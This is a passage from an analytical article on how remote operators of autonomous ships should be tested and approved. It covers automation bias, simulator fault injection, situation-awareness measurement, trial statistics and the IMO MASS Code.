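Attitudes have not changed much with newer AI. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), Jirak and colleagues analysed 66 completed questionnaires, about half of them from captains and watch officers. Respondents looked at images of two collision-avoidance scenarios and described what they would do. They then saw an assistant's decision, with scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it.

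Most respondents found the output easy to understand. Their trust was moderate and practically the same in the simple and crowded scenarios, and the study found no significant differences by age or sea experience. They mostly disagreed that the assistant had changed what they intended to do. In written comments, some welcomed it as support for young officers, while others feared that those officers would stop thinking for themselves or never learn to judge traffic.

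The respondents had little reason to change their minds, because the assistant's decisions were always correct and their own answers generally matched the expected ones. The result therefore does not show that navigators resist AI advice. The study also provides no evidence about how they would respond to wrong advice, since the assistant never gave any.

McGuirl and Sarter's experiment is more informative because it measured what pilots did. Fewer stalls are evidence of better decisions, whereas higher trust might only mean that the display was persuasive. The experiment also suggests that information about a system's weaknesses can improve judgement, although it tested pilots rather than ship operators.

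### Whether the software's plan should come first

Showing the decision first, as van de Merwe and colleagues propose, could bias the operator. The pilots who replanned flights around storms tended to treat the computer's route as the default once they had seen it, even when they explored others. A supervisor who first sees a 12-degree turn may then read the analysis and sensor layers mainly to confirm that decision.

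One remedy is to let the operator decide first. Jirak and colleagues did this by collecting each respondent's own assessment before revealing the assistant's. On a ship, the screen could show the traffic without the software's plan, prompt the officer to enter a manoeuvre, and then display the two together. An officer who has chosen to slow down because of a fishing boat would then have to work out why the software is turning towards it.

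This takes time and would be a bad idea in an urgent call. If the ship will turn in two minutes unless someone stops it, the operator has to know immediately. Hiding the turn to protect the operator's independence could lead to two conflicting orders. Here van de Merwe and colleagues have the better argument, and the display should show the ship's decision first, next to the countdown.

The order should therefore depend on how much time there is and whether the operator has been following the traffic. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies and goes further by proposing a system that estimates the operator's state and adjusts what it explains and when. This could spare a busy operator some reading. But if the estimate is wrong, the screen may omit information the operator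 needs, and a layout that keeps changing loses the main advantage of Porathe's fixed one. Letting operators open further layers themselves is simpler and less likely to surprise them.

None of these ship studies compared the two orders using a mixture of good and bad plans, so the size of the bias at sea is unknown. The evidence from pilots is strong enough to justify a small precaution. On quiet stretches, the software could occasionally withhold its plan for an encounter still well over ten minutes away and let the operator choose a turn first. The operator would get some practice, and the company would learn how often its operators' choices differ from the software's plans. The software would still need to be ready to act if the operator did not respond.

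## Testing the supervision and getting it approved

Even if a company has carefully chosen the tasks, staffed the remote centre and designed the screens, it has to test its operators in a simulator to find out, before an accident, whether they would notice a lost radar echo or refuse a bad turn. The company has to simulate both problems repeatedly and count how often operators respond correctly. The flag state, the country that registers the ship, then has to decide whether the results are good enough.

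### One fault in a quiet watch

The simulator should reproduce the company's own remote centre, with the same software, screens, number of ships and other duties. Qualified operators stand a normal watch of, say, four hours, and nothing goes wrong for at least the first hour. Then, at a random moment, the testers introduce a single fault without warning. Some watches should contain no fault, so that operators can't assume one is coming and the company can count unnecessary takeovers.

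In the head-on meeting, the testers could use three kinds of fault:

- **Announced:** The radar fails when the red ship is six miles away, and an alarm sounds. The operator knows at once that something is wrong, so this tests how well they take over.
- **Silent:** The software loses the red ship's echo and drops its planned turn without an alarm. The raw radar picture and the forward camera still show the ship. This tests whether the operator was following the traffic.
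- **Wrong advice:** The software misses the small fishing boat and proposes 12 degrees to starboard. The starboard camera shows the boat. This tests for decision bias.

Evidence of the silent fault and the bad advice has to appear somewhere the operator could reasonably look. If no screen showed the boat, the operator's acceptance of the turn would be evidence of a weakness in the sensors, not in the operator.

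A second group, chosen at random from the same pool of operators, handles the same encounters without the software. Each operator navigates one ship by hand, using the same radar and cameras. Without this group, the company can't tell whether an operator missed the boat because of the advice or because the boat was hard to see. If the aided operators watch six ships each, a third group should use the software with only one ship, to separate the effect of the software from the effect of the workload.

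In *The MASS Code*, an opinion article from July 2026, Ramidi recommends similar material for training: degraded sensor data, intermittent communications, conflicting targets and incomplete information. Ramidi would judge operators by the quality of their decisions, when they intervene and how well they recover, not just by whether they remember a procedure. That is a good standard for approval too.

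Even a four-hour simulator watch will probably overstate how well operators perform, because people in a simulator expect trouble sooner or later. Airport security partly addresses this problem by projecting images of fake weapons into real X-ray scans. When a ship is in open water, a remote centre could occasionally hide a real vessel's symbol from one operator's screen while a second operator watches the true picture. It should not add vessels that don't exist, since the operator might turn a real ship to avoid one.

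### What to record

| Measure | What counts |
|---|---|
| Faults detected | The operator reports the fault, or acts on it, while a turn can still help |
| Time to detect | From the start of the fault to that report or action |
| Correct diagnosis | The operator can say what has failed and what is steering the ship |
| Time to act | From the start of the fault to the first command that makes the ship safer |
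| Wrong advice followed | The share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts or lets go ahead |

Tests should score detection and diagnosis separately. *Manawanui*'s officers noticed that the ship was not turning, but they mistakenly blamed the thrusters. Looking at a screen should not count as detection either, because *Royal Majesty*'s officers copied positions from a display without noticing the warning on it.

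Average detection times can mislead because they leave out operators who never notice the problem. Suppose that seven of ten operators notice the lost echo, after two minutes on average, and three never do. The average is two minutes. If a better display helps those three to notice after eight minutes, the average rises to 3.8 minutes, even though more operators now notice the loss. A more useful figure is the share of operators who acted before the deadline in the time budget. In the head-on meeting, that deadline is the moment when the ships are two miles apart.

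The share of operators who follow wrong advice is meaningful only when compared with the share of unaided operators who make the same mistake. Suppose 12 of 30 aided operators turn towards the fishing boat, and so do 3 of 30 unaided operators, who didn't see it. The advice has then raised the error rate by 30 percentage points, from 10% to 40%. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for that increase runs from about 9 to 51 percentage points. The test should also include encounters with correct advice, so that the company can measure the benefit of the advice as well as the harm.

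### Freezing the simulator

These measures show that an operator failed but not always why. To find out what operators knew, researchers can use the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988 and Kaber and Endsley used with their target game. The researchers freeze the simulator, blank the screens, and ask the operators questions, then compare the answers with what the simulator was doing.

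For instance, an operator may estimate that the red ship is four miles away when it is actually 4.2. If the researchers decided beforehand to accept errors of up to half a mile, the answer counts as correct. They score perception, understanding and projection separately.

SAGAT relies partly on memory because it blanks the screens, and an operator who knows where to find a number may not have memorised it. An alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), leaves the screens on and times the answers, assuming that people who are following the situation answer faster. But a question can prompt the operator to check something they had been neglecting. With either method, asking about the red ship just after its echo vanishes would reveal the fault, so the questions should come in separate watches or at the very end of one.

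Asking operators how aware they felt is much easier than testing their awareness, but people can't report what they don't know they have missed. On *Royal Majesty*, the second officer would presumably have given himself a good score an hour before the grounding, since he had checked the GPS and was "on track". In a 2020 meta-analysis, *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness*, Endsley found that the two kinds of measure diverge.

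Self-ratings would be nearly useless for approving individual operators if felt awareness correlated only weakly with actual awareness. If the correlation were 0.3 (an illustrative figure) and both were normally distributed, about 60% of the operators whose self-ratings were in the top half would also be in the top half for actual awareness, compared with 50% by chance.

Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, notes that good situation awareness is a common requirement for systems under test, but there is no standard method or metric for measuring it, so measurement varies and is sometimes poor. Aviation has gone further, and Harris, Mansikka and Virtanen describe the assessment of pilots' awareness and workload as a component of aircraft certification. They also point out that pilots work in teams. In a remote centre, the engineer may know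 that a radar is faulty while the navigator does not, so testers should ask both the same questions.

A high SAGAT score shouldn't be enough for a pass. Across many studies, scores from all the common measures of situation awareness are only moderately related to performance. They are better for explaining why operators missed a fault than for predicting that they will notice one.

### How many clean trials are enough

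Suppose that 30 operators each face one silent fault and all 30 notice it. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With 30 trials, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%. So operators who miss nearly one fault in ten would produce a perfect result one time in twenty. After a perfect result, the company can therefore claim with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 10%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

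| Clean trials | Highest miss rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

To show a miss rate below 1%, the company needs about 300 trials without a miss. It needs 473 if operators miss one fault and 628 if they miss two. At one fault per four-hour watch, 300 trials take 1,200 hours of simulator time for each kind of fault.

Good operators would often fail such a test. Operators who miss one fault in 200 on average, half the allowed rate, would have only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a miss. To have an 80% chance of passing, they would have to miss fewer than one fault in 1,300.

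Small tests are much better at exposing bad supervision than at proving near-perfect supervision. Operators who miss 20% of silent faults would get through 30 trials without a miss only about once in 800 attempts. A regulator could therefore reasonably require 30 trials from everyone, as long as nobody treats a run without misses as proof of near-perfect supervision.

All of these figures assume that the trials are independent, which they are not if the same few people take part repeatedly. An operator who never checks the raw radar will miss the lost echo every time, while a colleague who checks it every five minutes will catch it every time. Repeating the trial with either of them adds little. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by

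1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of trials per operator and ρ (rho) measures how alike one operator's results are, from 0 for no more alike than anyone else's to 1 for identical. Suppose ten operators complete 30 trials each. If ρ is 0.1, their 300 trials are worth about 77, and a clean result shows only that the miss rate is below about 4%. If ρ is 0.3, they are worth about 31. If it is 1, they are worth ten.

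Testers also can't estimate ρ from a perfect result, because all the operators score the same. They have to take ρ from other data or assume the worst. Repeated faults make operators more alert than they would be on an ordinary night.

Companies may not need to show a miss rate below 1%. If the software fails in one encounter in 10,000 and operators miss at most 10% of those failures, they will miss a failure in at most one encounter in 100,000. But the 10% has to hold for operators who see failures that rarely, and the automation conundrum suggests that they will miss a larger share than people in a simulator.

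### The people who judge the software

Testing the software takes far more scenarios than testing its supervisors, and people can't judge all of them. In *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (2025), Vasanthan, van de Merwe and two colleagues, all at the classification society DNV, discuss what human testers still need to do. The paper doesn't include an experiment.

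One prototype tests collision-avoidance software automatically. A program generates encounters by varying the weather and the ships' positions, courses and speeds. The software handles each encounter in a simulator, and another program, called the test oracle, determines whether the software passed. A search method then uses the results to generate more encounters of the kind the software handles badly.

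Even eight variables with ten values each give 100 million possible encounters, which would take more than three years to run at one a second. Vasanthan and colleagues picture the encounters on a curve that runs from those a ship will meet within months to those it might meet once in a century. Testing can stop at the point on the curve where the remaining risk is acceptable, but that point is hard to identify.

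The oracle also needs numbers that the collision regulations don't supply. The regulations deliberately use flexible terms such as "ample time", "readily apparent" and "good seamanship". Researchers have tried to turn these terms into formal logic or into scores and penalties, but Vasanthan and colleagues consider the problem unsolved. In the head-on meeting, someone has to decide whether a 12-degree turn is large enough for the other ship to notice, because the software passes if the oracle's threshold is 10 degrees but fails if it is 15.

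Another difficulty is that nobody has a good baseline for how safely navigators avoid collisions, because human behaviour is so hard to measure. Approval usually requires a new design to be at least as safe as a conventional one, a principle that also appears in guidelines from DNV, the Korean Register and Bureau Veritas. The unaided group in a fault-injection test would supply a small part of the missing baseline.

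Vasanthan and colleagues want experienced people to set up and monitor the automatic tests, examine the results, make spot checks and run difficult cases themselves. This teaches testers what the software can and can't do. The researchers argue that as software takes over navigators' tasks, testers "inherit" some of the navigators' responsibility.

Testers who review thousands of automatic passes could develop the same problems as the navigators, because they too are supervising a reliable machine, and a verdict of "pass" is a kind of advice. Random spot checks are unlikely to catch rare errors. If the oracle has wrongly passed one encounter in 1,000, a tester who checks 100 of them has less than a 10% chance of seeing an error. It would be better for testers to concentrate on encounters that only just passed, and to judge some of them before seeing the verdict. The test manager could also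 include a few known failures labelled as passes and count how many the testers catch.

An approval can also go out of date, because developers will keep updating the software and it is hard to predict how a change in complex code will affect its behaviour. Vasanthan and colleagues think that a single approval may not be enough and that testing may have to continue throughout the software's life.

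### What the MASS Code requires

The MASS Code, which IMO adopted in May 2026, is voluntary, and its provisions for companies and governments are worded with "should". It took effect on 1 July 2026 for cargo ships on international voyages, and IMO invites governments to apply it to ships under 500 gross tonnage where practicable. It excludes naval ships, so it would not have covered *Manawanui*.

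Crew and remote operators should be able to interpret the software's output, verify its decisions "as appropriate" and override it. The override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. Operators should get "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situation awareness and take charge, and should "always be able and prepared to take over". If an ore carrier sails with an empty bridge while the officer sleeps in a cabin, the flag state will have to decide whether that officer meets this requirement.

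Every ship should have a human master who is responsible for it at all times and has the means to intervene. The master may work ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one can be in charge at a time. Each needs time to understand the situation before taking over. The code does not limit how many ships one master or operator may supervise.

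A remote centre needs a certificate for each ship it operates. Its operators should know the state of the link to the ship, which systems they can control and which location has control. Only one location should be able to control the ship at a time, and both the ship and the centre should clearly display which one. If a centre is approved for one ship per operator and then gives an operator a second, the flag state may need to review the assumptions behind the approval.

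**Alarms.** Each situation should produce no more than one alert where practicable, with enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and choose an action. Stations that show alerts from several ships should sort them by ship and be able to pass some of them to another station. The ship should also raise an alert when a critical system is about to leave the conditions it was designed for. These measures don't help with faults that the software doesn't detect. For software that monitors a ship's stability, the code calls for continuous supervision by an independent function or a person able to detect failures. The code's chapter on navigation has no equivalent provision.

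**Training.** Remote operators should hold at least the qualifications that the international convention on seafarers' training (STCW) requires for their role. They also need training in remote operation and have to demonstrate their competence. Crews and remote operators should practise emergencies and system failures together. The provision closest to the out-of-the-loop problem is a line under watchkeeping that duties should be designed "to maintain operational attentiveness", with no explanation of how to do this.

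### Which tests the code demands

To get approval, a company submits a plan for testing the ship and its systems. The plan should cover unexpected inputs, the system's reaction to faults, and the fallback states a ship enters when it can't continue normally. Testing may include simulation, but simulation should not replace full-scale trials. Remote operators should take part in "real-case scenarios" before the ship gets its certificates.

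| Test | What the code says |
|---|---|
| The software's reaction to faults and bad inputs | Demanded |
| Operators taking part in realistic trials | Demanded, with no pass mark |
| Takeover after an alarm | "Ample time", with no figure and no specified test |
| Operators noticing a silent fault | No specified test |
| Operators rejecting wrong advice | No specified test |
| An unaided group for comparison | Safety should match a conventional ship's, with no method for showing it |
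| Measuring situation awareness | Defined, but with no method of measurement |

A flag state could still demand the missing tests. Under the code, the test plan should verify the effectiveness of every safety measure on which the risk assessment relies. If a company assumes in its risk assessment that an operator will catch the software's errors, the operator is one of those measures, and the company should have to show how often operators do so. This interpretation follows naturally from the text, and it would stop a company from relying on human supervision without testing it.

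The flag state decides most of the details and agrees the evaluation criteria with the company. It can authorise a classification society to issue the certificates. It can also issue provisional certificates that let a ship operate during testing, in a limited area and with extra safeguards. Updates that might affect the software's compatibility, security or stability can lead to another survey, but the code does not specifically require new tests of the operators.

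Another useful requirement is that ships keep logs for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct their operation, including the software's decisions. A company that analysed these logs before deleting them could find late takeovers and unnoticed faults.

IMO put off some of the hardest questions about supervision. Saudi Arabia proposed provisions on how people and automation interact, but IMO's safety committee postponed considering them until an "experience-building phase", when governments will report how the voluntary code works in practice. Detailed guidance on training will also come in that phase, followed by mandatory standards.

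The committee aims to adopt a mandatory code in 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this unrealistic and suggested 2036. In May, the committee's working group ran out of time to design the experience-building phase and left that work to the December 2026 session.

### Goals or fixed limits

The code is largely goal-based, so it sets out what a ship must achieve and lets the company choose how. Liam Talbot, in *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice* from the marine engineers' institute IMarEST, calls this sensible. Autonomous ships range from small survey vessels to large remotely operated ships, and the technology changes too fast for rules about particular solutions. Panos Stavrakakis, quoted in IMarEST's *MASS Code*, argues that prescriptive rules can hinder both efficiency and safety.

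The history of remote supervision supports them. A rule written in 2015 might well have allowed six ships per operator, as MUNIN planned, on very little evidence. A single limit on takeover time would also not suit all waters, because three minutes is too long in a narrow harbour and needlessly strict in mid-ocean.

But goals are hard to enforce when nobody has agreed how to test them. One flag state might accept 60 seconds as "ample time" for a takeover, while another might require six minutes for the same ship. Shipowners can choose where to register, so the more lenient state may attract more ships. A fixed limit would make results comparable and let an outsider see who had failed. Talbot, too, warns that the industry could fragment if every company, classification society and regulator interprets the code separately, and wants a common way to trace each requirement to the evidence that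 a ship meets it.

IMO does set fixed limits for equipment. At the same session, its safety committee decided that a new type of ship's radio should be working within two minutes of being switched on, and that a lifeboat's release mechanism should withstand six times its maximum working load in a test. Engineers know how to measure these things, but nobody yet has good enough data to set an equivalent figure for operators, so a number chosen now would be little better than a guess.

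A reasonable compromise is to set the test method before setting the limits. Every company would run the same kinds of injected fault on a long watch, include an unaided group, and have to meet the deadline from its own time budget. It would report the number of operators, trials and misses, not just that it passed. These figures could go on the form that governments will use to report their experience, which IMO still has to design. If ten companies each tested 30 different operators, they would have 300 trials between them by the time IMO has to decide on mandatory limits. The combined figure would describe the average remote centre, so one bad centre could still go unnoticed among nine good ones unless the form also showed each company's results.
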